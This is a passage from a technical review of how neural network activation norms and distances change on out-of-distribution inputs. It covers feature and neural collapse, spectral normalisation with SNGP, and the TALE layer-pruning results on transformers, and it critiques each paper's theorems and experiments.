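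Theorem 4.1 gives an upper bound on the output for OOD inputs. It assumes that a smaller network could already fit the data with γ = 1. Gradient flow on a deeper and wider network then finds weight matrices that are nearly rank one, meaning that each layer responds to almost a single direction. If the OOD activations at any one layer have an average component of at most ε along that direction, the average size of the output is at most about

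C₀ (ε + c^(1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where L is the number of layers and c is a constant.

As printed, this bound is weak. Its second term approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, and C₀ has to be at least 1 for the network to fit the data, so the bound for a very deep network is no lower than the output required on training examples. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter term that goes to zero with depth, and the theorem was probably meant to use that term.

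Even the tighter version applies only to OOD activations that are not aligned with the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that OOD activations usually aren't, because nothing in training aligns them with it. A ten-class network also needs more than one direction per layer, which makes it more likely that an unfamiliar activation will align with one of them and pass through without shrinking much.

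Proposition 4.2 adds a bias to the last layer. The trained bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples with the smallest margin (label times output). It therefore approximates the OCS only if these examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. For example, if 90% of all labels are positive but the smallest-margin examples are evenly split, the bias is zero.

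### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues instead explain the gap by treating the norm as a kind of confidence. For a given input, each ReLU either keeps its value or sets it to zero, so in a network without biases, the layers after an activation a act as a single matrix C with one row per class, and the class scores are Ca. Replacing each entry of C with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and multiplying by a gives the scores of what they call a hidden classifier.

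If the activation vector is a = (3, 0, 2), a class with signs (+1, −1, +1) gets a hidden score of 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, and a class with signs (+1, +1, −1) gets 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. No pattern of signs can score more than the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, which here is 5. If training makes the active entries match the positive signs of the correct class, the L1 norm equals the top hidden score. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the match improved during training and the gap between the norm and the top score shrank.

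If classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar images, those images should have smaller norms. But the equality fails when the patterns don't match. For a = (3, 3) and two classes with signs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), both hidden scores are 0 but the L1 norm is 6. An unfamiliar image that activates the features of two classes at once could therefore have a large norm even though the classifier's confidence is low.

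The argument does not depend on the labels being meaningful. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of label, then using the L1 norm to separate CIFAR-10 images from six other datasets.

| Labels used in training | Separates OOD images from training images? | Does this carry over to new CIFAR-10 images? |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | Yes | Yes |
| Each image its own class, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
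| Each image its own class, without copies | Yes | No |
| Random choice of two labels | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

Learning to tell some images apart is enough for a network to produce larger activations on its training set than on unfamiliar inputs, even if the labels are noise. This gap extends to new images from the training distribution only if images with the same label have something in common. An in-distribution (ID) norm profile should therefore come from held-out images, because a network that has memorised its training set may produce large activations only for the images it was trained on.

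### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, attribute small norms to the absence of familiar patterns. A classifier learns features that respond to patterns in its training images, such as wheels or wings. An object from a new class contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features respond, and the network may have no features for the object's new patterns. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the entries above 1 in its penultimate activations. The average count was about 10 for images of the six known classes and about 6 for images of the other four.

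The missing features could belong to the background instead of the object. To check this, researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, blurred only the object in each picture, and recorded how every feature changed. They then looked at 857 images of seven new kinds of object. In the image with the lowest top score, object-related features reduced that score by about 7.5 compared with a typical familiar image. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of the reduction. Across all the new images, such features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

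The hypothesis implies that hiding a known object should make it look new to the classifier. Dietterich and Guyer confirmed this by blurring the known objects. The AUROC for separating known from new objects by their top class score fell from 0.671 to 0.540, not much better than chance.

It also implies that more varied training should improve detection of new classes by adding features. In one experiment, ten CIFAR-100 classes were treated as known and another ten as new. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, though images of new classes still activated fewer features than images of known ones.

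### Where the explanations disagree

These explanations overlap a lot. If the familiar features correspond to the directions a layer responds to most strongly, an image without those features also lies outside those directions. The explanations make different predictions in a few cases.

When a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object, Dietterich and Guyer predict that a detector will miss the new object, because the familiar one activates its features as usual. A batch of such photographs might be easy to tell apart from the training set, and so count as strongly shifted by Kang and colleagues' measure, without having shorter activations.

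Kang and colleagues found that blurring faces also reduced norms in a network that predicts age. This is a problem for the hidden-classifier explanation because the network has no class scores for the norm to match. Both the alignment of activations with weights and missing features can explain the result.

The alignment explanation has more difficulty accounting for training with a single label. Under Proposition 4.1, a network without biases must have large activations for training images even if every label is the same, but Park and colleagues found that the norm did not separate familiar from unfamiliar images in that case. A real network could fit a constant label using its biases alone, so the mismatch would be a limit of the simplified model, not evidence against alignment in ordinary classifiers.

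Park and colleagues found fewer nonzero entries for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, while Dietterich and Guyer found more large entries for familiar images. These findings can both be true if familiar images activate a few features strongly and unfamiliar images activate many weakly. For example, (5, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero entry and norm 5, whereas (1, 1, 1, 1) has four and norm 2. Dietterich and Guyer note that the pattern they found doesn't hold for the smallest activations.

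If losses compound, the gap should be widest at the end of the network. Park and colleagues found that the norm separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better in deeper layers. But the 2023 version of *Block Selection Method* shows that in a ResNet-18, the norm separated them less well in the last block of layers than in the block before it, so the penultimate layer isn't always the best place to look for the effect. Losses could still be compounding in that network, since the average norm can fall further while the spread around it also grows.

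### Inputs that make activations longer

Scaling up an input has the opposite effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the class scores are

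f(αx) = αVx + a

where V and a are fixed for that region. Hidden activations have the same form, so their norms also grow about linearly with α unless Vx is zero.

The scores of different classes usually grow at different rates, so the network's confidence in one of them approaches 100% as α increases. If two classes have scores of 0.2α and 0.1α + 1, the second has a probability of 71% at α = 1, the two are tied at α = 10, and the first has a probability of 99.99% at α = 100. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% for almost every input, provided that no two classes have identical rows of V in any region.

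This is compatible with shrinkage, because the mechanism described above depends on an input's direction, which scaling doesn't change. In the three-coordinate example, (0, 30, 40) has the same low gain of 0.6 as (0, 3, 4), but its output has norm 30, six times that of the familiar activation. Dividing each layer's norm by the norm of the input would separate the effect of the input's length from that of its direction.

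Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be scaled, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a natural maximum, such as some sensor readings.

Norms can also rise without scaling. Kang and colleagues found that blur reduced norms in the age-prediction network, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, increased them. The noise also raised the predicted ages and moved them away from the OCS. They are not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noisy images were unfamiliar overall but contained a lot of one familiar feature.

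They report that adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, are another exception. In an MNIST classifier, these inputs had larger norms than the original digits throughout the network.

### Batch and layer normalisation

Normalisation does not appear to remove the effect. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, with LayerNorm and with neither, and found similar trends in all of them.

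At test time, batch normalisation shifts and scales each feature by the same amounts for every image, estimated during training, so it doesn't remove differences in norm between images. LayerNorm gives every vector nearly the same norm, but the measurements are of Wφ, the features after multiplication by the weights, and vectors of equal norm can have different norms after that multiplication. For example, (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) both have norm 5, but if W keeps only the first two coordinates, the results have norms 5 and 3.

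### Newer networks often show the reverse

Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and smaller networks. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared norms in a range of newer image classifiers, with and without pretraining on extra data. Natural images from outside the ImageNet classes tended to have larger penultimate-layer norms than ImageNet images. They conclude that the earlier finding does not hold in general, and note that Park and colleagues relied mostly on simple networks trained for a very long time.

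The contradiction is most direct for the work on new classes. Kang and colleagues mainly studied familiar classes with a changed appearance, and norms could fall for a drawing of a magpie but rise for a photograph of an animal that isn't in ImageNet. Their theorem also describes the limit of very long training, which may not reflect how people train current models.

Noise and single-colour images, though unfamiliar, did have small norms in most of the newer networks. Müller and Hein explain the single-colour case by the lack of variation in the image, which gives the network little to respond to. If so, the small norms may have little to do with the training set, as with dim images. Lack of variation may also explain part of the drop on ImageNet-Sketch, where the drawings often have large empty areas. It is a less likely explanation for ImageNet-R, where many pictures are as colourful as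 photographs.

Activation norms depend on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Müller and Hein compared four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. Norms varied strongly both between and within ImageNet classes in three of the models, but little in the fourth. When norms differ strongly between classes, a new image may have a large norm simply because it resembles a class with large norms.

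Vision transformers also apply LayerNorm just before the classifier. According to *GEODE* (2026), this makes their final norms approximately constant and removes the signal that norm-based detectors use. The three transformers with widely varying norms show that this isn't true of every model, possibly because the learned scale after LayerNorm can stretch some entries far more than others. *GEODE* uses activations from before the final LayerNorm during training to preserve the variation in norms, but leaves open whether its method works for transformers pretrained on large datasets.

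*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detection methods on ResNet-50s trained in many different ways, and repeated the tests on a vision transformer. Its results suggest that many detectors were implicitly tuned to the activations of convolutional networks such as ResNets. A detector that treats a small norm as a sign of unfamiliarity may therefore work well on the networks it was developed for, but rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones on a newer network.

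## When distances between representations collapse

Unlike a norm, a distance depends on where other activations lie. Under a shift, the activations of unfamiliar inputs can crowd together, away from those of familiar inputs. They can also overlap with those of familiar inputs, as the activations for dogs did with those for cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Unfamiliar inputs are fairly easy to detect in the first case, but in the second they may be impossible to detect from the layer where the activations overlap.

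### Crowding and overlap

Suppose a layer's activations have two entries, and the familiar inputs belong to two classes centred on (10, 0) and (−10, 0). We compare them with three sets of unfamiliar inputs:

| Inputs | Activations | Mean distance within the set | Mean distance to nearest familiar neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar, crowded | (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1.6 | 9.5 |
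| Unfamiliar, overlapping both classes | Same as the familiar inputs | 14.0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, overlapping one class | (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1), (10, −1) | 1.3 | 0 |

A distance profile that compares inputs within a set would show that the unfamiliar inputs are crowded together, but not that they overlap with both classes. The profile would also fall if all the unfamiliar inputs overlapped with a single class, so we can't determine from a low profile whether unfamiliar inputs are easy or impossible to separate from familiar ones. For that, we need their distances to stored activations from familiar inputs.

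*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains crowding by how activations move during training. In a network with random weights, all inputs start with similar activations. Each training step changes the weights θ to move the activations of the training images x_m, which also moves the activation h(x) of any other input x, at the rate

dh(x)/dt = − Σ_m (∂h(x)/∂θ) (∂h(x_m)/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂h(x_m)

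where L is the training loss. The product of the first two factors measures how similarly x and x_m respond to a change in the weights. Inputs that respond like the training images move with them, and the rest stay near the starting point. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the digits moved away quickly while pictures of clothing stayed behind.

The same equation suggests that overlap is more likely when representations respond similarly to changes in the weights. Representations of dogs probably respond much as those of cats do, so training that moves the cat representations would move the dog representations in a similar way.

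### Why training discards differences

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study this overlap under the name feature collapse, the mapping of clearly different inputs to nearly the same activation. They trained a network to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, then gave it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed among the activations of one class.

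A classifier can collapse features because its labels depend on only some of the differences between inputs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, illustrate this with a linear model. For a simple version, describe each image by two numbers: x₁ is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and x₂ is unrelated to the class. A layer computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and weight decay adds a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂². A larger w₁ helps to separate the classes, but w₂ only adds to the penalty, so training drives it to zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) then produce the same z. No later layer can tell them apart, although a detector that reads an earlier layer still could.

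Some training objectives reward collapse more directly. In deep kernel learning, a network passes its activations to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. The loss includes the term log |K + σ²I|, where K holds the similarities between training activations and σ² is the noise variance. For two inputs with similarity k, the determinant of K is 1 − k², which falls to zero as their activations merge. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, training can therefore lower this term by moving activations together, which makes the distances that the Gaussian process relies on less reliable.

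### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had classified every training image correctly. The last-layer activations of the training images in each class shrank towards the class mean. The class means moved to equal distances from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that this change is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero.

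With C classes, this arrangement needs only C − 1 dimensions. The penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries, so the representations in a fully collapsed ten-class network would vary along only 9 of 2,048 directions.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that neural collapse is common on training images but does not always extend to new images of the same classes. For example, it does not for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A distance profile, like a norm profile, therefore needs held-out images as its reference. Otherwise, ordinary new images could look unusually spread out.

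The features that distinguish a new class may lie in directions along which familiar images no longer vary. If the weights remove those directions for every input, a tiger's representation can end up among those of cats. But the weights may instead keep those directions, with familiar images sharing nearly the same value along them. A tiger could then still differ from familiar images, and could even be easier to detect, because a small offset stands out when familiar activations have almost no spread. Neural collapse on familiar images therefore doesn't prove feature collapse for unfamiliar ones.

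### Training on one narrow domain

Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that losing directions is especially harmful when the training data are narrow. If every training image is a tissue slide, the images share the features that distinguish slides from satellite photographs. Those features don't help predict the labels, so the network can lose them without doing worse in training. A network trained to tell frogs from trucks needs a wider range of features, some of which may also respond to a change of domain.

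They trained ResNet-50s on eight narrow datasets, holding back about a third of the classes in each, and measured the effective rank of the activations:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank (of 2,048) | Share of variance within classes |
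|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 1% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 90% |

In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. Neural collapse predicts a similar rank for any classifier trained long enough, so the low rank alone doesn't show that narrow data caused it. Fine-tuning DINOv2, a vision model trained on varied images without labels, provides better evidence. As it trained on narrow data, its effective rank declined and it generally got worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

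Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute the high ranks for waste and rocks to greater visual variety within each class. Those datasets are also small, with about 2,300 and 1,200 training images, while each of the first five in the table has at least 14,600. Training lasted 300 passes through each dataset in batches of 256, or about 1,500 weight updates for rocks and 17,000 for satellite images. Collapse progresses with training, so the difference in rank may partly reflect the number of updates.

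They also derive a bound on how far the nearest-neighbour distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can differ:

difference ≤ ε + 4τ²

Here ε is the difference along the class directions, and τ² limits the average squared norm outside them for both groups. The printed bound is too tight because it applies to unsquared distances, but its 4τ² term comes from a lemma about squared distances. Suppose familiar activations lie exactly on their class means and unfamiliar ones lie 0.1 away, outside the class directions. The two groups' nearest-neighbour distances then differ by 0.1, but the bound allows only 0.04.

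The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar activations have little norm outside the class directions. But in the experiments, they had more norm outside those directions than familiar activations did in 28 of 30 dataset splits for the six low-rank datasets. Detectors could still use some of this difference, so narrow training seems to weaken the signal without removing it. When the test images came from other domains, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.912 across the eight datasets.

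### Bounding distances from both sides

Researchers have tried to prevent feature collapse by requiring the network to roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the two-sided (or bi-Lipschitz) condition is

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs 10 apart must have activations between 5 and 20 apart. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, since inputs that differ can't share an activation. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving its activation a long way, which could make an ordinary image with a little noise look unfamiliar.

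*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) enforces the condition with residual connections, which have the additive form h(x) = x + g(x). Transformers also use this form.

Suppose g can multiply a distance by at most α, where α is less than 1. The copied x preserves the original distance, and g can cancel at most a fraction α of it. The new distance is therefore at least (1 − α) times the old one, and at most (1 + α) times. After L such blocks, the constants are

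L₁ = (1 − α)^L and L₂ = (1 + α)^L

Spectral normalisation limits α. After each training step, it estimates the most that a weight matrix W can stretch any vector. If this exceeds a chosen limit c, it rescales W so that the maximum stretch is c. For example, when c = 0.9, a matrix that can triple a vector's length is multiplied by 0.3. Spectral normalisation alone gives only the upper bound, because a matrix that never stretches a vector can still map some nonzero vectors to zero. The lower bound also requires the copy of x.

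This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten blocks with α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 35% of their original size or grow to 2.6 times it. With α = 0.9, they can shrink by a factor of ten billion or grow by a factor of about 600. A small α gives a useful guarantee but limits how much each block can change its input.

van Amersfoort and colleagues describe two alternatives. A gradient penalty adds a cost to the loss when the activations respond too strongly or too weakly to a change in the input, but it is only a soft constraint and is sensitive to its weight in the loss. Reversible layers can guarantee both bounds, but they need much more memory and can be hard to train.

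Preserving distances in the activations helps only if the output layer uses those distances. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an activation lies from the boundary between classes, so it can be very high even far from all the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and call the combination SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process).

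### How much of the benefit comes from the bounds

Liu and colleagues tested each part of SNGP separately. They scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches OOD inputs with fewer false alarms. Two tests used a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, and the third used BERT, a language model, to detect requests that none of a chatbot's 150 services could handle.

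| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10, shown CIFAR-100 | Trained on CIFAR-100, shown CIFAR-10 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.835 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.859 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.905 | 0.801 | 0.880 |

Spectral normalisation helped in all three tests when the output layer was a Gaussian process, but it had little or no benefit on its own. This fits the argument that preserving distances helps only if the output depends on them.

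But the theorem doesn't explain these gains. Its lower bound disappears once g can stretch distances by a factor of 1 or more, because g can then cancel x completely. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for the Wide ResNet because smaller limits hurt its accuracy. They suggest that convolutional layers needed the larger limit because the method controls their stretching imprecisely and because batch normalisation and dropout rescale it. For BERT they set c = 0.95 but constrained only one layer near the output, since they had found that the pretrained layers already preserved distances well.

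van Amersfoort and colleagues also constrained batch normalisation, after finding that it could stretch a feature by a factor of up to about 12. They still needed a limit of 3, and they acknowledge that the layers that reduce an image's resolution break the condition anyway.

Their own results look much stronger, but the comparison also changed the network. For one deep kernel method trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.498 without the constraints to 0.959 with them. The unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained one used a Wide ResNet. An ordinary Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation or a Gaussian process scored 0.932. Much of the gain may come from the change of network, although residual connections are themselves part of the method.

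### Does preserving distance help to find errors?

Detecting house numbers is a different task from predicting which familiar objects a network will misclassify when images are degraded. Postels, Segu and colleagues studied the second task in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) by adding noise, blur and other corruptions to CIFAR images. They used AUROC to measure how well the model's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones.

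On corrupted CIFAR-10, SNGP scored 0.833, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary network's softmax uncertainty and 0.850 for an ensemble of networks. DDU, which also uses spectral normalisation but measures how typical an activation is of the training data, scored 0.673. In a simulated driving test with changes in daylight and rain, DDU scored 0.467, worse than chance. SNGP scored 0.853 in the driving test, slightly below softmax uncertainty at 0.854, although Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently beat softmax uncertainty.

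Since SNGP and DDU constrain distances in the same way, the gap between them probably comes more from how they use the activations. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important parts of uncertainty. SNGP's prediction reflects both, but DDU leaves out distance from the boundary. An image can be typical of the training data and still lie between two classes, where errors are likely.

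Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints on networks trained on handwritten digits, then rotated the digits by up to 180 degrees. If preserving distances were the source of the benefit, stronger constraints should have improved the ranking of errors. For DUQ, which uses a gradient penalty, stronger constraints correlated with a worse ranking (−0.83). Only MIR showed a clear positive relationship (0.76), and it trains the network so that a decoder can reconstruct the input from its activations, without constraining distances.

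### Pixel distance and meaning

Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraints don't consistently help because Euclidean distance means little for images. In a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 3.2. Adding a small object that changes 16 pixels by 0.5 moves it a distance of only 2. A network that preserved these distances exactly would treat the change in lighting as a larger change than the new object.

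Liu and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the condition leads a network to preserve differences in meaning, because the upper bound keeps meaningless pixel changes from altering the representation too much and the lower bound keeps meaningful changes from being lost. This would follow if the input distance d already measured meaning, but spectral normalisation limits how much each block stretches Euclidean distances between its input vectors, and for an image classifier those vectors start as pixels. The theorem doesn't establish that the preserved distances are meaningful, and van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves describe input distances as less meaningful for images.

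The missing distinctions can instead come from another network. Yang, Kar and colleagues used DINOv2 as a frozen teacher. They removed from its activations the directions that separate the class averages, then trained a ResNet-50 to predict both what remained and the usual labels. The average effective rank rose from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses, though it fell from 79.0 to 64.9 on waste. Across the eight datasets, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.912 to 0.956 for images from other domains, and from 0.724 to 0.776 for the held-back classes.

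These gains don't isolate the effect of restoring distances, because the ResNet also learned from a teacher that had been trained on far more varied images. When the student was also a DINOv2, the AUROC for other domains rose only from 0.914 to 0.920. The teacher's own activations separated other domains almost perfectly, such as satellite photographs from tissue slides, with an AUROC of 0.996. Their AUROC was only 0.623 on the held-back classes, such as a new type of tissue.

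## Distance profiles of transformers under shift

Sharma and colleagues deleted layers from transformers without retraining them and measured how the distances and errors changed. They used small transformers trained on straight lines and language models fine-tuned on mathematics or code. By "adapted geometry" they mean the norms, distances and variances that a model shows on the data it was adapted to. They claim that unfamiliar inputs distort this geometry, and that deleting the right layers improves predictions on those inputs by undoing part of the distortion.

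### How TALE chooses layers

*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the method for choosing these layers, TALE (task-aware layer elimination). It needs a trained model and 500 to 1,500 labelled examples of a task. TALE deletes one layer, measures accuracy on the examples, puts the layer back and does the same for every other layer. It then permanently removes the layer whose deletion gave the highest accuracy and starts again with the smaller model.

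Naim and colleagues kept deleting layers until accuracy fell 8% below that of the full model, while Sharma and colleagues stopped when no further deletion improved the score. Deleting a single layer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard school mathematics problems from 39% to 59%.

TALE selects which layers to remove using only accuracy, not geometry. When Naim and colleagues used the cosine similarity of representations to guide the choice instead, removing two layers reduced accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 79.5% to 58.5%.

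Choosing the best of many candidates on the same examples used to measure the gain exaggerates it. Suppose none of the 32 deletions changes the true accuracy, but chance moves each measured score by about one percentage point. The best candidate would still appear about two points better than the full model. A separate test set would remove this bias, but Sharma and colleagues don't describe one for their language models. An appendix also lists their main regression result as a validation error.

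### Straight lines with a known training range

For the regression test, Sharma and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on lines of the form

f(x) = ax + b

Each prompt contains up to 40 values of x with their outputs f(x), followed by a new x whose output the model has to predict. During training, a and b came from U(−1,1), the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and the values of x came from the same range.

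They then drew a and b from wider ranges and ran TALE separately for each. The mean squared errors for the model pruned on U(−2,2) were:

| Range of a and b | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| U(−1,1), ID | 0.000008 | 0.0118 |
| U(−2,2), OOD | 0.0405 | 0.0344 |

Pruning reduced the error on the wider range by 15% but made the ID error almost 1,500 times larger. When Sharma and colleagues ran TALE on ID data, it identified no layers to remove.

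A quarter of the lines drawn from U(−2,2) have both coefficients inside the training range, so this OOD set partly overlaps the training distribution. If pruning increases the error on that quarter as much as it does on the ID set, the error on the other three quarters must fall from about 0.054 to 0.042, or by 22%. The pruned model's average error on U(−2,2) is still over 4,000 times the full model's ID error, so pruning removes only a small part of the OOD error.

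The benefit of removing layers depends on the shift. Removing layers did not reduce the error for ranges up to U(−1.5,1.5). It reduced the error by about 20% for U(−3,3) but only 7% for U(−10,10). In a second model, trained on polynomials of degree 1, 5 and 9, it reduced the error by at most about 3% on lines with coefficients from U(−3,3) or wider. But when Sharma and colleagues tested that model on the Runge function, a bell-shaped curve outside its training family, removing six layers reduced the error by 61%.

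### Swapping the training and test ranges

Sharma and colleagues took the model trained on lines with coefficients from U(−1,1) and tested it on lines with coefficients from U(1,2), so none of the test lines fell within the training range. They measured the median distance from the last token to the earlier tokens of the same prompt. The OOD distances rose to about 385, above the ID profile. After TALE pruned the model for U(1,2), the distances shrank towards the ID profile.

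This result has at least two explanations. Large distances might be harmful in themselves, and pruning would help by shrinking them. Or the model may work best when distances match those it produces on familiar data. Under either explanation, successful pruning would reduce the distances in this test.

Sharma and colleagues swapped the training and test ranges to check whether pruning works by shrinking distances or by reducing their mismatch with the ID profile. They trained a model on U(1,2) and tested it on U(−1,1). If pruning worked by shrinking distances, it should have shrunk them again, but they grew towards the ID profile. The mismatch therefore seems to be what matters, whether the distances are too large or too small.

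The growth in the swapped test is more informative than the contraction in the original test. Norms usually rise along the residual stream, so we expect deleting layers to reduce distances whether or not it helps the model. In the swapped test, distances grew even though TALE removed nine of the twelve layers. Sharma and colleagues don't report the errors for this test, so we don't know how well the remaining three layers predicted the lines.

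The size of the outputs might explain why the distances differed before pruning, which the swap doesn't explain. Outputs of a line with coefficients from U(1,2) have a root mean square of 1.76, about 2.6 times the 0.67 for coefficients from U(−1,1). The network converts each number into a vector with learned weights, so larger outputs will usually be further from the other tokens even before the first layer. In the swapped test, the unfamiliar outputs are the smaller ones, which would reverse the gap. Sharma and colleagues found much less difference in the distances to the x tokens, whose values come from the same range in every test.

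They also conclude that the network amplifies the shift, because the gap grows through the intermediate layers. But the gap is a difference in raw distances, which can grow even when the ratio of the two profiles stays the same.

### Language models fine-tuned on mathematics and code

Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on mathematics. Their ID reference was MATH500, a set of 500 problems ranging from basic arithmetic to competition mathematics. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as OOD data. They took 200 prompts from each and measured the same distance as in the regression test.

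The two profiles separated after layer 14, with larger distances for MMLU, and stayed apart through the final layer. Removing layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 moved the MMLU profile towards that of MATH500, and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 44.1%. The same deletions disturbed the MATH500 profile and reduced accuracy on MATH500.

They ran TALE on three other fine-tuned models, including two based on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model with about 15 times as many parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after TALE:

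| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 (ID) | 87.5 → 87.5 | 94.0 → 94.0 |
| Mathematics | MMLU Math | 36.7 → 44.1 | 47.0 → 54.0 |
| Mathematics | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.7 → 86.7 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
| Code | Code Alpaca (ID) | 55.0 → 51.0 | 81.0 → 78.0 |
| Code | MMLU Math | 43.0 → 45.4 | 41.0 → 44.6 |
| Code | MMLU high-school computer science | 74.0 → 78.0 | 85.0 → 88.0 |
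| Code | MMLU college computer science | 53.0 → 61.0 | 78.0 → 81.0 |

TALE improved every OOD score but no ID score. The OOD gains are weaker evidence than they look, because TALE accepts a deletion only when the score rises, so it can't lower the score on the examples it uses to choose deletions. Selection noise probably can't explain gains of seven points on a large set of questions, but it could explain much of the smaller gains. Each of the two computer-science tests has only 100 questions, so the largest gain there is eight more correct answers.

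The Code Alpaca rows are also puzzling because the original table marks both as cases where no deletion helped, so TALE should have left the models and their scores unchanged. The lower scores may be for the best model with a layer removed.

Sharma and colleagues report distance profiles for the Llama model but not for the larger model, GPT-OSS. Their GPT-OSS results support the claim about accuracy, but we can't tell whether pruning also brought that model's distances closer to an in-distribution profile.

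### Problems with the Llama comparison

According to the appendix on fine-tuning, the Llama model was trained on the MATH500 problems. Its training set combined 20,000 problems from another collection with ten copies of each MATH500 problem, and training covered the whole set three times. The model was therefore trained about 30 times on every problem in the ID reference, together with its solution.

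This affects both the accuracy and the profile. If the model has memorised the solutions, almost any deletion is likely to lower accuracy, so the lack of an ID gain may reflect memorisation more than a match between the layers and mathematics in general. The reference profile may also describe memorised problems. The experiments with random labels showed that norms in classifiers can differ between training images and new images from the same distribution, and distances in a language model could behave similarly. Mathematics problems kept out of training would make a better reference.

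The GPT-OSS model trained for one pass on 10,000 examples from what the paper calls the same mathematical corpus. It isn't clear whether those examples included MATH500 problems.

The prompts also differ in length and format, either of which could change the distances regardless of familiarity. For example, the last token usually precedes a single letter in an MMLU question but a worked solution in a MATH500 problem.

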